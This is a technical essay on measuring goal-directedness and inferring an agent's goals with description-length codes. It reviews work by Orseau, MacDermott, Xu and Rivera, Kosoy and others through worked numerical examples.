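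Assigning a probability to each action has a practical advantage, because an observer can then encode a record of behaviour as it comes in, however short it is. To use the high-scoring set, the observer must know the agent's whole policy, including what the agent would do in situations nobody has seen it face.

### Three codes for the same two wrong turns

The forager turned towards food in 18 of its 20 situations. The description of the goal "food" has the same length under every code, so we can leave it out of the comparison.

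Picking out the forager's policy from those that score at least 18 took 7.7 bits, plus 4.4 to state that threshold. Picking it from only the 190 policies with exactly 18 hits takes 7.6 bits, plus the same 4.4 to state the score. An observer who already knows that the forager errs 10 per cent of the time can instead encode each turn separately, using log₂(1/0.9), or 0.15 bits, for a right turn and log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, for a wrong one. All 20 turns together then take 9.4 bits.

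That last figure is too favourable, because the observer could know the error rate only by counting the mistakes first. An observer who doesn't know the rate can average over all rates from 0 to 1 with equal weight. The forager's turns then have a probability of 1/3,990, or 12.0 bits. This is exactly the length of the code that states the score and lists the policies with that score, just as averaging over biased coins gave the same lengths as stating the number of ones.

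So the choice of code hardly matters for an agent that does well, but it matters a great deal for one that reliably avoids the goal, such as a forager that turns towards food in only two of 20 situations.

| Code for the mistakes | Bits for 18 hits | Bits for 2 hits |
|---|---|---|
| Policies that do at least as well, and the threshold | 12.1 | 24.4 |
| Policies with exactly the same score, and the score | 12.0 | 12.0 |
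| Known error rate (10 or 90 per cent) | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| Average over all error rates | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Average over error rates below one half | 11.0 | 24.1 |

Without a goal, either policy takes 20 bits. Under the exact-score code, ascribing the goal of food to an animal that flees from it saves 8 bits. Including the better policies in the high-scoring set prevents this. As the last row shows, an observer who prefers error rates can also prevent it by allowing only rates below one half.

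The one-sided codes distinguish the hungry animal from the frightened one, because they compress the second forager's policy under the goal "avoid food". A language for goals can presumably express that goal in a bit or two more than "food". One could defend the codes that treat both animals alike on the grounds that the second forager's behaviour plainly has something to do with food, but the goal "avoid food" captures that connection too.

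### Agents and devices

Anyone who wants to infer an agent's goals with Bayes's theorem must choose a model of its mistakes. In 2016, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a way to ascribe preferences to things inside a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all change according to one fixed rule. He combined Bayes's theorem with Dennett's idea that we may treat a system as having goals when this helps us predict it. But *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) points out that he did not consider specific models of behaviour. Without such a model, an observer who has a way to weigh goals still can't work out how well each one fits.

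Orseau and colleagues supplied such a model in 2018 and tested it. In their comparison of agents with devices, the probability of a system's actions is a weighted average over goals u for an agent, and over rules d for a device:

M_agent = sum over u of w(u) × P(actions | u)

M_device = sum over d of w(d) × P(actions | d)

Before seeing anything, the observer considers the two equally likely. By Bayes's theorem, the probability that the system is an agent is then

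M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

Each explanation can be treated as a one-part code. If the agent code is 10 bits shorter than the device code, the odds are 2^10 to 1 that the system is an agent.

For a single goal, the model agent takes one of the best available actions with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε, where ε is its error rate. Averaging over all values of ε gives

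P(actions | u) = F × 1/(T + 1) × 1/(T choose h)

where T is the number of steps and h is the number of steps on which the system took a best action. The factor F accounts for choices among equally good or equally bad actions. If there are four possible moves and only one is best, F includes 1/3 for each mistake, because the observer still has to state which of the three wrong moves the system made. The forager has only one wrong turn in each situation, so F is 1 and the formula gives 1/21 × 1/190. This is the 1/3,990 from before.

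In the test, a triangle moved one square at a time through a small simulated grid with walls and four balloons (red, green, blue and magenta). The four possible goals, one for each balloon, each had a weight of 1/4, so stating a goal took 2 bits. A device could react only to its last move and to what was in front of it: a wall, an empty square or a balloon of one of the four colours. That makes 24 combinations with four possible responses each, so there were 4^24 (about 280 trillion) possible rules.

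The device code learns the rule by predicting that the triangle will respond to a combination as it has before, with more confidence after each repetition. If a combination comes up six times and always gets the same response, the six moves take 6.4 bits. Combinations that never come up take no bits, so only the part of the rule that the triangle uses adds to the length of the message.

The experimenters steered the triangle along various paths. The next table gives their results, converted to bits. With four equally likely moves, a code that used neither a goal nor a rule would take 2 bits per step.

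| Path | Bits as a device | Bits as an agent | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 26.0 | 54.1 | Almost 0 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 26.2 | 16.3 | 99.9% |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 120.5 | 103.9 | 99.999% |
| Following the walls | 29.0 | 65.7 | Almost 0 |
| Heading for one balloon, then another | 93.0 | 43.7 | Almost 100% |
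| 100 random moves | 204.3 | 207.9 | 8% |

The roundabout trip to the blue balloon shows that an agent can make many mistakes and still look like an agent. The path was nearly twice as long as it had to be, but describing it by its goal still took 28 fewer bits than the 132 needed for 66 arbitrary moves. Orseau and colleagues explain that the blue balloon was hard to reach, which made up for the detours.

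The path with a change of goal required a different agent code. A triangle that goes most of the way to one balloon and then turns round serves neither goal well, and with a single fixed goal the agent code took 132.9 bits, far more than the device code. Orseau and colleagues therefore allowed the goal to change, with a probability of 1/(t + 1) at step t. This reduced the length to 43.7 bits. For an agent that never changes its goal, the option adds at most log₂(t + 1) bits by step t, which is less than 7 bits after 100 steps. (The switching code did not combine well with the formula for averaging over error rates, so they averaged over 50 fixed rates instead.)

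When the triangle followed a random path, the observer concluded with 92 per cent confidence that it was a device. But both codes were longer than the 200 bits needed to encode 100 arbitrary moves, so neither explanation captured any pattern. The comparison was weak because it forced the observer to choose one of them. If the test had compared a two-part code with a baseline, the observer would have ascribed neither a goal nor a rule.

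The wall-following path has a similar problem. Orseau and colleagues say the triangle might appear to want to avoid walls, but seems less like an agent once we know its rule, "when there is a wall in front, turn right". They may be right, but avoiding walls was not one of the four goals, so the test compared the rule only with the hypothesis that the triangle was searching badly for a balloon.

None of the paths came from a system with a known goal, because people had chosen them to look purposeful or mechanical. The results therefore show that the method agrees with its designers' intuitions in clear cases. Orseau and colleagues suggested comparing the method with other people's judgements next.

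### When worse mistakes take more bits

An agent with a flat error rate is as likely to make a disastrous mistake as a trivial one. Real agents tend to be more careful when more is at stake, and the code for their mistakes can reflect this.

Suppose that 18 of the forager's situations offer a full meal worth 1, the other two offer a crumb worth 0.1, and the forager misses only the crumbs. With a flat error rate of 10 per cent, its policy still takes 9.4 bits. The alternative is to make each action's probability proportional to e^(β × value), where β measures how strongly the agent responds to differences in value. At β = 0 it acts at random, and as β increases it chooses the best action more and more reliably. With β = 5, the forager's 18 meals take 0.2 bits and the two missed crumbs take 2.8, for a total of about 3 bits. The "at least as well" set gives a similar answer. Only four policies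 do as well as this forager, since a better one has to get every meal and can differ only in the crumbs, so picking out its policy takes 2 bits. (None of these figures includes the bits for the error rate, β or the score.)

MacDermott and colleagues based a measure on this kind of agent, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. Entropy measures how unpredictable a policy's actions are. For each level of expected utility that some policy can reach, they take the most unpredictable policy that reaches exactly that level. The idea is to assume nothing about the agent except how well it does. In standard decision problems, these policies have the exponential form just described. MEG is then

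max over q of the average of [log q(actions) − log(1/n)], summed over all decisions

where q stands for one of these policies, n is the number of available actions, and the average is over what the agent actually does. The second term is the code length under a uniform baseline, and the first is minus the code length under the goal. MEG is therefore the number of bits (or nats, units of about 1.44 bits, if the logarithms are natural) that the goal saves in describing the agent's decisions.

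Their example is a mouse that finds cheese on its left or right with equal probability and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. Each decision takes 0.50 nats to encode under the goal of getting the cheese, compared with 0.69 without a goal. MEG is the difference, 0.19 nats, or 0.28 bits. For a mouse that always goes towards the cheese, it is 1 bit. For the original forager, with two ordinary mistakes, MEG is 0.53 bits per decision, or 10.6 bits for all 20, which is the difference between 20 bits and the 9.4 bits for a known error rate.

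The saving is overstated because it leaves out the bits needed to specify β and the utility function. The observer chooses the β that fits best, and can choose the utility function from a large class. If that class includes functions of the agent's actions, every policy that makes no random choices gets the highest possible score, through its copying goal. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider only functions of other variables, such as the agent's position. They say that, for the same reason, measuring how far a language model is directed towards the text it produces would tell us little. A footnote mentions penalising complex utility functions as an alternative, but they did not do this.

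MEG also does not distinguish pursuing a goal from avoiding it. Its value stays the same when the utility function is multiplied by any nonzero number, including a negative one. A mouse that always runs away from cheese therefore has the same MEG with respect to cheese as one that always runs to it. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this and consider it somewhat reasonable, because MEG measures how unlikely it is that the mouse succeeds or fails by accident. They also suggest a correction that makes the result negative for any policy that does worse than random.

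The "intention quotient" in *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) scales an agent's probability of reaching an outcome from 0, for the policy least likely to reach it, to 1, for the policy most likely to. The score therefore distinguishes seeking an outcome from avoiding it, and a mouse that always avoids cheese scores 0. But it doesn't account for how many policies do equally well, so an agent can score 1 even when half of all policies would do the same.

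MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, but most of the top row is a cliff. The goal is worth +10, each cliff square −10 and every other square −1, and wind pushes the agent one square closer to the cliff 30 per cent of the time. They calculated MEG for the true reward and used a small neural network to search for the utility function with the highest MEG.

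In one experiment, researchers extended the goal from one square to two, three and four, and used an optimal policy for each version. MEG for the true reward fell from 37.8 nats to 21.4 and 16.8, then rose slightly to 18.9. An easier goal is weaker evidence of purpose, since more policies achieve it. MEG for the network's utility functions stayed between 32 and 36 nats. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its path better than the true reward did.

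The gap of 16.5 nats for the largest goal shows what the method misses by not counting the length of descriptions. In a two-part code, the network's function would give a shorter total than the true reward only if stating it took less than 24 bits more. Listing the network's hundreds of weights would take far more than that. But "the nearest goal squares" might well be short enough, and the observer would then ascribe a narrower goal than the one that produced the policy. For the one-square goal, the search scored 34.3 nats, below the true reward's 37.8. The method guarantees only a lower limit, because the search can stop at a function that is merely better than similar ones.

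The other experiment mixed random moves into the optimal policy. With 10 per cent random moves, MEG for the true reward was only 2.4 nats, a surprisingly steep drop given that the agent still chose the best move nine times in ten. The network found a utility function that scored 26.1 for the same policy. With 50 per cent random moves, MEG for the true reward was 0.2 nats, and with 80 per cent it was close to zero.

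The likely explanation is that the experimenters' model of mistakes differed from MEG's. The experimenters made the agent err at a fixed rate, however serious the error, so it sometimes moved towards the cliff for no reason. MEG treats serious mistakes as rare, so encoding such a move under the true reward takes many bits unless β is very low, and a very low β means the good moves take more bits too. An observer who used MEG to choose between the two goals would therefore have rejected the real one.

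MacDermott and colleagues also prove a theorem about means and ends. If the forager's turns affect its health only through the food it gets, then its MEG with respect to food is at least as high as its MEG with respect to health. The better an observer can describe the means, the less the end can add to a prediction of the forager's turns. Without a penalty on descriptions, the end can never have a higher MEG than the means.

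### Drawing goals at random

Both methods start from a list or class of goals and calculate how well each one fits. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera tried to avoid this calculation. They generate policies in three ways:

- by choosing every action at random
- by drawing a random reward for every state or move and finding a policy that is optimal, or nearly so, for those rewards
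- by doing the same with rewards on only a few states or moves and almost none elsewhere, which they call sparse rewards

The goal-directedness of a policy is then a ratio of two probabilities, such as the chance of getting the policy from random rewards divided by the chance of getting it from random actions. The base-2 logarithm of this ratio is the number of bits saved by a one-part code. This code averages over all rewards, so it doesn't identify a goal.

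Calculating these chances directly would mean going through all possible rewards, so Xu and Rivera trained a classifier, a program that learns from examples to guess which method produced a policy. If the two methods are equally common and the classifier gives a probability of c for the first, the ratio is c/(1 − c). A policy with c = 0.8 has a ratio of 4, which saves 2 bits.

They ran the classifier on 10,000 random decision problems with 10 states and 4 actions, in which every action had a deterministic result and the agent could always stay where it was. The most useful clue was how often a policy stayed put, followed by how many states it could reach next. Policies that were optimal for some reward stayed put less often and could reach more states. A neural network did no better than a simple statistical formula, and neither could reliably separate policies with sparse rewards from those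 with rewards everywhere.

The signal disappeared in less regular problems, where actions had random results. Xu and Rivera drew 10,000 random rewards and found the best policy for each, and no policy came up more than three times. With 10 states and 4 actions there are about a million policies, so 10,000 policies picked at random would have repeated about as rarely. Making the rewards sparser did not change this. In such an environment, learning that a policy is optimal for some random reward barely helps an observer compress it.

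Xu and Rivera also trained classifiers on Taxi, a simple simulation in which a driver collects and delivers a passenger. The classifiers worked well on policies like those in the training data but gave puzzling results on others. In one check, they altered 70 to 80 actions in each successful policy so that the taxi got stuck in loops, but the classifiers' ratings hardly changed. Further changes suggested that the classifiers were measuring how often the taxi stayed in the same place. Xu and Rivera count this as evidence against their method and call the Taxi results inconclusive.

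Their last test used LLaMA-2-7B, a language model Meta released in 2023. They trained some copies on mathematics problems by correcting one random token (a word or part of a word) in each answer, and others by correcting every token. A classifier learned to tell the two groups apart from the models' internal activity, and could also do so for models trained on a different set of problems. It placed models corrected on ten tokens between the two groups. Its accuracy was above 70 per cent for the models corrected on every token.

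Correcting one token is analogous to giving a sparse reward. But the test shows only that sparse and dense training leave different traces in this model. It doesn't measure what the model tries to achieve. Xu and Rivera warn that the test may not carry over to other models, and that outside toy examples nobody has a correct answer to compare such ratings with. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

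### Charging for the goal

The tests from 2018 and 2024 barely counted the length of a goal's description. Orseau and colleagues assigned 2 bits to each of their four goals, so this length had no effect on which balloon the observer chose. MEG does not count it at all. Xu and Rivera's sparse rewards are a rough substitute for short descriptions, but their rating does not single out any reward whose description could be measured. Later work has used more realistic agents and better ways of searching for goals, but no test from 2025 or 2026 seems to add the length of the goal's description to the length of the coded behaviour.

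The closest method is *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025), which writes the goal as a short Python program. A language model takes examples of expert behaviour, writes reward programs and revises them where they fail. The method keeps the best programs for the next round. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues tested it on simulated walking robots, using an open-weight language model to write the programs. Robots trained on the inferred rewards earned between 83 and 98 per cent as much true reward as robots trained on the true reward.

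Sapora and colleagues start from the observation behind the two-part code, that a reward is often much simpler to state than the policy that maximises it. The length of their reward programs could be counted, but they select programs only by how well the reward separates expert behaviour from other behaviour, and rely on the use of code to keep the rewards simple. If a program trains robots badly, the language model also adds intermediate rewards along the expert's path. This makes sense for training, but it lengthens the program without bringing it any closer to what the expert wanted.

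Other recent work changes what counts as a mistake. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a 2025 measure that compares a language model's performance with what its abilities allow. The paper also proposes judging an agent by its internal beliefs as well as by the facts. A forager that can't see to its left would then not be marked down for missing food there. In a two-part code, the observer would normally have to count the bits needed to describe such a limitation, because otherwise any mistake could be excused by adding one. Separate tests of the agent's eyesight would justify leaving out those bits, because the observer would then know about the limitation before looking at the choices.

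Biologists can count mistakes as wasted effort. In 2025, Chis-Ciure and Levin, in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, proposed measuring an organism's intelligence as

K = log₁₀(cost of a random search / cost of the organism's search)

where both searches look for the same goal under the same physical constraints. One unit of K is about 3.3 bits. They modelled an amoeba following a chemical trail and a flatworm regrowing its head after exposure to barium, and found that such organisms search between 200 and 10^21 times as efficiently as chance. That is a range from about 8 to 70 bits. The quantity resembles Kosoy's g, because a searcher who tries policies at random until one succeeds needs 1/p attempts on average, where p is the share of policies that succeed.

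However, the researcher chooses the goal in advance, and K includes no penalty for specifying it. The result also depends heavily on the random search used as a baseline. Chis-Ciure and Levin warn that unfairly handicapping this search would make any organism look highly intelligent.

An older experiment did charge for the goal. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, inferred a robot's task from one or two examples of its behaviour. They represent a task as an automaton, a small diagram of states and transitions that accepts some paths and rejects others, and look for the task that minimises

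size(task) + θ × surprise(behaviour, given the task)

The size is the number of bits needed to write down the automaton. The surprise is the code length of the robot's actions, in nats, for the same kind of agent that MEG assumes. Together, the size and the surprise form a two-part code, except for the weight θ, which the researchers set to 1. Since a nat is about 1.44 bits, each bit of the task's description then counts about 1.44 times as much as a bit of behaviour. In a pure two-part code, θ would be fixed at about 1.44.

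Their robot moves around a grid of 8 by 8 squares containing lava, water, drying areas and charging points. In one example, wind pushes it into the water, and it then detours to a drying area before heading for a charging point. If the task were only to avoid lava and recharge, the detour would be surprising. The search therefore considers a longer task that also requires a wet robot to dry off before recharging. The extra rule takes some bits to state but makes the detour much less surprising, just as the predator clause explained the forager's two wrong turns.

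The method found this rule in both experiments. In one, the observer already knew that the task involved recharging and avoiding lava, and saw a single unfinished path. The search found a probable task in fewer than six attempts. In the other, the observer did not know this at the start and saw two complete paths. The method also inferred that touching lava meant failure. In both experiments, it found short descriptions faster than either a search that tried automata in order of size or one that revised automata without using the surprise to decide where to change them.

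Even so, the inferred tasks differed from the true one. Some of the automata differed in what they required after certain events, but they led to indistinguishable behaviour in this grid within the 15 steps that the robot planned ahead, and many had exactly the same total. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues regard this as a basic limit of learning from examples. If a task includes avoiding a certain kind of square and the grid contains none, watching the robot there cannot reveal that part of the task.

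## When does the shortest code settle on the agent's own goal?

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues inferred tasks that fitted their robot's behaviour but differed from the task it was carrying out. Whether this counts as success depends on what the observer wants to do with the inferred goal.

Prediction is the easiest use of an inferred goal, because an observer who only wants to know which way the forager will turn tomorrow can use any goal that gives the right answer, even if the forager has a different one.

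A more ambitious observer wants to identify the agent's own goal, or one that differs from it only in scale and zero point. The two utility functions must then agree on which gambles are better, as well as on the order of outcomes. Squaring a utility function that runs from 0 to 1 keeps the order of outcomes but changes which gambles the agent prefers. Before squaring, a certain outcome worth 0.6 is better than an even chance of outcomes worth 0 or 1, which has an expected utility of 0.5. After squaring, the certain outcome is worth 0.36 and the gamble is still worth 0.5, so the agent prefers the gamble.

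Kosoy wants to use the inferred goal to help the agent, which is harder still. In what she calls superimitation, a helper receives another agent's policy and pursues the same goals significantly better than that agent. Most work on inverse reinforcement learning aims only to match the original agent, or to beat it by being less noisy. A superimitator has to do things the original agent never did, and in those cases nobody can check the inferred goal against the original agent's behaviour.

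### What more data can settle

MDL theory gives strong guarantees about prediction when one of the candidate models is true. Barron and Cover (1991), in *Minimum complexity density estimation*, proved a limit on how slowly the MDL choice approaches the truth. They called it the index of resolvability, and Barron and Cover's published correction gives it as

min over q of [ L(q)/n + D(p‖q) ]

Here p is the true distribution, q is a candidate model, L(q) is its code length and n is the number of observations. D(p‖q) is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average number of extra bits per observation from coding with q instead of p. As n grows, the first term shrinks towards zero but the second stays the same, so a wrong model can be the best choice only for a while. If the true model takes 17 bits, the index is at most 17/n, which is 0.57 after 30 observations and 0.017 after 1,000. The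 MDL choice approaches the truth nearly as fast as a method given the right family of models in advance.

These results apply to independent observations from a single source. An agent's situation today often depends on what it did yesterday, so goal ascription needs a more general result. *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation* (Hutter, 2009) proves that MDL predictions converge to the true probabilities for any list of models that includes the true one, even for predictions about the whole infinite future. In one version of the theorem, the models predict outputs from inputs, and the inputs can come from anywhere in any order. If we take situations as inputs and actions as outputs, the observer needs to model only the agent, not the situations it will meet.

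The theorem doesn't guarantee that the observer will ever identify the true model. Hutter describes a coin with a fixed bias and a rival model in which the bias varies around the same value by smaller and smaller amounts. The MDL choice can keep switching between the two forever, although their predictions become indistinguishable. Chance may also affect whether an observer can identify the true model. If a forager's first turn takes it to an island without predators, its later behaviour will never show whether it would have avoided them.

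In the simplest case, the agent never errs and each candidate goal requires one particular action in every situation. MDL selects the shortest goal that the agent has not yet contradicted. At most 2^17 goals can have codewords of 17 bits or fewer, so if the agent's goal takes 17 bits, the observer makes at most 131,071 wrong predictions before reaching it. The observer could instead predict by a weighted vote of all the surviving goals, giving each a weight of 2^(−length). Every wrong prediction then eliminates at least half of the remaining weight, so the observer makes at most 17. Poland and Hutter (2005) found in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction* that MDL can predict exponentially worse than such an average even when all the models are biased coins. An observer who only wants predictions should therefore average over goals.

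### Two goals and thirty situations

To see how much behaviour it takes to identify a goal, consider an agent that follows goal B perfectly. Goal A takes 12 bits less to state, and the two goals require different actions in three of the agent's 30 situations. Under B, the agent's policy is the only one with a perfect score, so it takes no further bits. Under A, the agent appears to make three mistakes. The number of policies with three mistakes or fewer is

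1 + 30 + 435 + 4,060 = 4,526

and picking out one of them takes 12.1 bits. B therefore gives the shorter description, by about 0.1 bits. In Kosoy's formula, B has 52 per cent of the weight and A has 48 per cent, if there are no other candidates. (Both goals count correct actions out of 30, so the correction for the agent's score would add the same number of bits to each.)

The next table shows how the comparison changes with the length of the record and the number of disagreements.

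| Situations | Disagreements between A and B | Bits for the policy under A | Lead of B over A, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 7.7 | −4.3 |
| 30 | 3 | 12.1 | 0.1 |
| 60 | 6 | 25.7 | 13.7 |
| 300 | 3 | 22.1 | 10.1 |
| Any number | 0 | 0 | −12 |

If the goals disagree in one situation out of ten, B has nearly 14,000 times as much weight as A after 60 situations. B also gains when the record grows without new disagreements, because it takes more bits to specify where A's three exceptions fall among 300 situations than among 30. A single disagreement is enough to favour B if the record covers more than 4,095 situations. An observer who knew that the agent never made mistakes would need only one disagreement, however short the record.

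In the last row, A and B require the same action in every situation the agent can face, so the policy takes no further bits under either goal. A stays 12 bits ahead, with 4,096 times as much weight as B, however many situations are observed. A still predicts every action correctly. But a helper with options that the agent never had could reach a situation where A and B disagree, and it would then almost certainly act on A, the wrong goal.

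### Happiness as a brain state

A reader of Kosoy's PreDCA proposal suggested that the formula could favour the wrong utility function for humans. One candidate rewards happiness as measured by certain chemical states of the brain, and another rewards "extrapolated" happiness, which is what people would value if they were much smarter. By the second standard, it would be bad to put everyone's brain in a vat and keep it in those chemical states. The chemical version is probably simpler, and the reader argued that an average person's policy serves both about equally well. The formula would then give more weight to the chemical version, and a powerful helper might start putting people's brains in vats.

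Whether the formula makes this mistake depends on what the person would do if offered the vat, and on how likely such an offer is. Suppose the chemical goal is 50 bits shorter than the extrapolated one. The person faces 1,000 everyday choices, each worth 1 unit under either goal, and gets them all right. The person would also refuse the vat, which is worth 10,000 units of chemical happiness, and this refusal is part of their policy even if the offer never comes.

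If the person thinks the offer has a probability of 1 in 1,000, accepting it is worth 10 units on average. Under the chemical goal, any policy that accepts the vat and makes up to ten everyday mistakes does at least as well as the person's. There are about 2.7 × 10^23 such policies, so picking out the person's takes 78 bits, and the extrapolated goal gives a description 28 bits shorter. If the probability is 1 in 100,000, accepting is worth only 0.1 units on average, and only one other policy does as well as the person's. Picking out the person's policy then takes 1 bit, and the chemical goal gives the shorter description, by 49 bits.

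The refusal is therefore very weak evidence if the person considers the offer far-fetched. An observer who has only a record of past behaviour lacks even that evidence, because nobody has made the offer. People do turn down drugs that would make them feel better, which is some evidence against the chemical goal, but it is unclear whether such choices add up to 50 bits.

### When every candidate is wrong

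The guarantees of Hutter and of Barron and Cover apply only if the true model is one of the candidates. This may not hold for people, because there may be no utility function in the observer's language that describes what they want. Hutter considers it an exaggeration to say that MDL can be used even when the true model is not a candidate, and says that at least one candidate has to be close to the truth.

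Vereshchagin and Vitányi's theorem that the shortest code also fits best at each level of complexity holds even if none of the candidate models is true. But a model that fits well need not be the true one. They imagine a fair coin that lands the same way 100,000 times in a row. A method that named a fair coin as the source would be right about the cause but would still be a bad method, because the data look nothing like typical tosses. Even an agent that wants nothing has a best-fitting goal in this sense. The observer can't use the quality of the fit to distinguish such an agent from one that has a goal, because no program can calculate that quality or even produce estimates that steadily approach it.

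A good fit to past behaviour also doesn't guarantee good predictions. In *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, Grünwald and Langford study rules for sorting items into two classes. Their code states a rule and then lists the items it gets wrong, much as the forager's code stated a goal and then the wrong turns. They construct a problem in which the best rule is wrong 20 per cent of the time, but the rule with the shortest code is wrong almost 36 per cent of the time, and adding more data never corrects this.

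The failure occurs when mistakes cluster in hard cases and the code treats them as equally likely in every situation. For example, a forager meets 1,000 situations, 200 of them in fog. It always finds the food in clear weather but turns the wrong way in 50 of the foggy situations. "Food" takes 5 bits to state, and specifying the forager's policy takes another 282, for a total of 287.

A contrived goal can reward finding food in clear weather and copying the forager's exact turns in fog. Listing those turns takes 200 bits. If the rest of the goal takes 30, the total is 230 bits, which is shorter than the code using "food" as the goal. In new situations, predictions based on the contrived goal are wrong 10 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for "food", because they are only guesses when there is fog. With ten times as many situations, a contrived goal with a longer list gives a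 code more than 800 bits shorter than "food" does.

The shortest code can keep missing the goal that predicts best only if the observer's language contains infinitely many other goals with short enough codes. In Grünwald and Langford's proof, the kth rule in the list takes about log₂ k bits, and Kolmogorov complexity allows codes this short. If the observer considers only a finite set of goals, the shortest code will settle on the one that predicts best, given enough data.

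Grünwald and Langford also describe a method that works with an infinite list. It selects the rule with the smallest value of

error rate + √[(ln(1/P) + ln m) / 2m]

where P is the rule's prior probability and m is the number of cases. For the foggy forager, this gives 0.12 for "food" and 0.29 for the contrived goal, so the observer would choose "food". The method balances simplicity against mistakes in a different way from a two-part code, and the total is no longer a description length.

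An observer who wants to keep the two-part code can allow a separate error rate for fog. Grünwald and Langford mention a similar practice for decision trees, where each branch has its own error rate. If the code records that all the mistakes happened in fog, it only has to identify the wrong turns among 200 situations instead of 1,000, which takes 159 bits. The goal and a definition of fog together take another 15 bits, for a total of 174. The code for the real goal is now 56 bits shorter than the code for the contrived one.

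### A goal or a bias?

Kosoy's formula has no error rates. An observer who uses it can explain the mistakes in fog only by changing the utility function, for example by making food in fog worth a thousandth as much as food in clear weather. The policies that do at least as well as the forager are then exactly those that make no mistakes in clear weather and at most 50 in fog, so the policy again takes 159 bits. The forager can't see in fog, but the observer would conclude that it hardly cares about food then. A helper that acted on this conclusion would leave the forager hungry in fog instead of showing it the way.

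The clause about predators in the original forager's goal raises the same problem. The observer is right to add it if the forager fears predators, but would also add it if the smell of predators confused the forager and made it turn the wrong way, because the behaviour would be the same.

Human biases are often regular enough for this to matter. A shopper might want to save money but overpay whenever an irrelevant high number is on display, which happens in 100 out of 1,000 purchases. If the goal is only to save money, specifying the shopper's policy takes about 465 bits. Adding a clause to the goal that says the shopper wants to pay more after seeing a high number might take 20 bits. An observer who prefers the shorter code would then conclude that the shopper wants to overpay, even if the shopper would be embarrassed to learn about the habit.

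Kosoy points out that people recognise irrational behaviour as irrational, and that learning about it usually changes what they do. She takes this as a sign that irrationality is not a basic fact about their preferences. A full policy includes what the shopper would do after a warning, so the observer has this evidence, but it counts towards the length of the code like any other behaviour. If the shopper stops overpaying when warned, the observer can add "unless warned" to the clause using a few more bits, and overpaying remains part of the goal. To treat overpaying as a bias, the observer would have to assume that what people do after reflection shows their goals better than what they do before.

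An observer can also explain an agent's mistakes by false beliefs. An older online discussion about inferring human values gives the example of a patient who is initially 90 per cent sure that homeopathy works. The patient takes a homeopathic pill when there is no time to think, but with more time realises that controlled trials show which medicine works, and follows their results. An observer can explain both choices if the patient wants whichever pill works and starts with a mistaken belief.

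The rival explanation is that the patient wants homeopathic pills when in a hurry and effective ones otherwise. For this one choice, the two explanations may be about equally long. The one that uses a belief is shorter overall if the belief also explains other behaviour, such as the patient's advice to friends, because the rival needs another clause for each new behaviour. The person who proposed the example acknowledged that searching for a goal and beliefs at the same time could overfit. A sceptic in the discussion preferred to predict what people would conclude after long deliberation, which doesn't require a theory of how their goals produce their behaviour.

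Beliefs also introduce an ambiguity that no amount of behaviour can remove. If one person thinks rain is half as likely as another does, but cares twice as much about everything that happens in rainy weather, the two make exactly the same choices. Only the product of probability and utility affects what an agent does, so Kosoy suggests inferring the product. This is enough for the helper she has in mind, which starts with the person's own beliefs and updates them on new evidence. A helper that replaced those beliefs with its own would need the utility function separately.

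### Do highly capable agents have unique goals?

Kosoy hopes that these ambiguities shrink as agents become more capable. There is no natural way to choose a goal for a rock, but an agent that does something very difficult may leave little doubt about what it is trying to do.

In 2020 she conjectured this about her first measure of goal-directed intelligence, g. Under the conjecture, every combination of a goal, a set of beliefs and a small loss ε has a threshold value of g. If a policy reaches that threshold under the true goal and beliefs, and also under some other pair, then an agent that acts optimally on the other pair loses at most ε by the true standard. An observer could therefore infer the wrong goal, but acting on it would do almost no harm.

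A critic replied that this wouldn't identify the utility function, because different functions can have the same optimal policy. Kosoy answered that the aim is to produce behaviour that serves the unknown goal, and that identifying the goal may be unnecessary. If the observed policy is already optimal, the helper can copy it. She hoped to extend the idea to an agent that does as well as possible with limited computing power and a helper that has more. She also said the conjecture was probably false as she had stated it, though another version might work.

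Kosoy's 2023 conjecture is about the utility function itself. It assumes that the observer knows the agent's beliefs and that the agent is perfect, meaning that it behaves as AIXI would with some computable utility function. Under the conjecture, two computable utility functions that lead to the same perfect policy are locally equivalent. Two functions are locally equivalent if every infinite course of events has a beginning such that, among all courses that share it, one function is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. The multiple and the constant may be different for different beginnings. Kosoy asked only for local equivalence because a small change in rewards that happens a limited number of times might not affect the best policy.

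A reader doubted this conjecture with an example from the game of go. If some strange position had a utility of −1.01 instead of −1, the winning strategy would presumably stay the same. Kosoy agreed that the conjecture was false and gave a counterexample. It starts with a utility function between 0 and 1 and an action that the perfect agent never takes. Changing the utility of everything that could follow this action to 0 gives the agent even less reason to take it, so the agent's policy is still optimal. But the new function is constant after that action and the old one generally isn't, so the two are not locally equivalent.

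Kosoy suggested four possible repairs:

- Allow only utility functions that depend on what the agent observes, and not on its actions.
- Allow only what she calls instrumental reward functions, which depend on what the environment could still do from that point on.
- Compare the two functions only on courses of events that the agent's policy can produce. She noted that this might not be enough for superimitation.
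- Require the policy to be optimal even after actions that the agent would never take. She did not know how to extend this to agents with a finite g.

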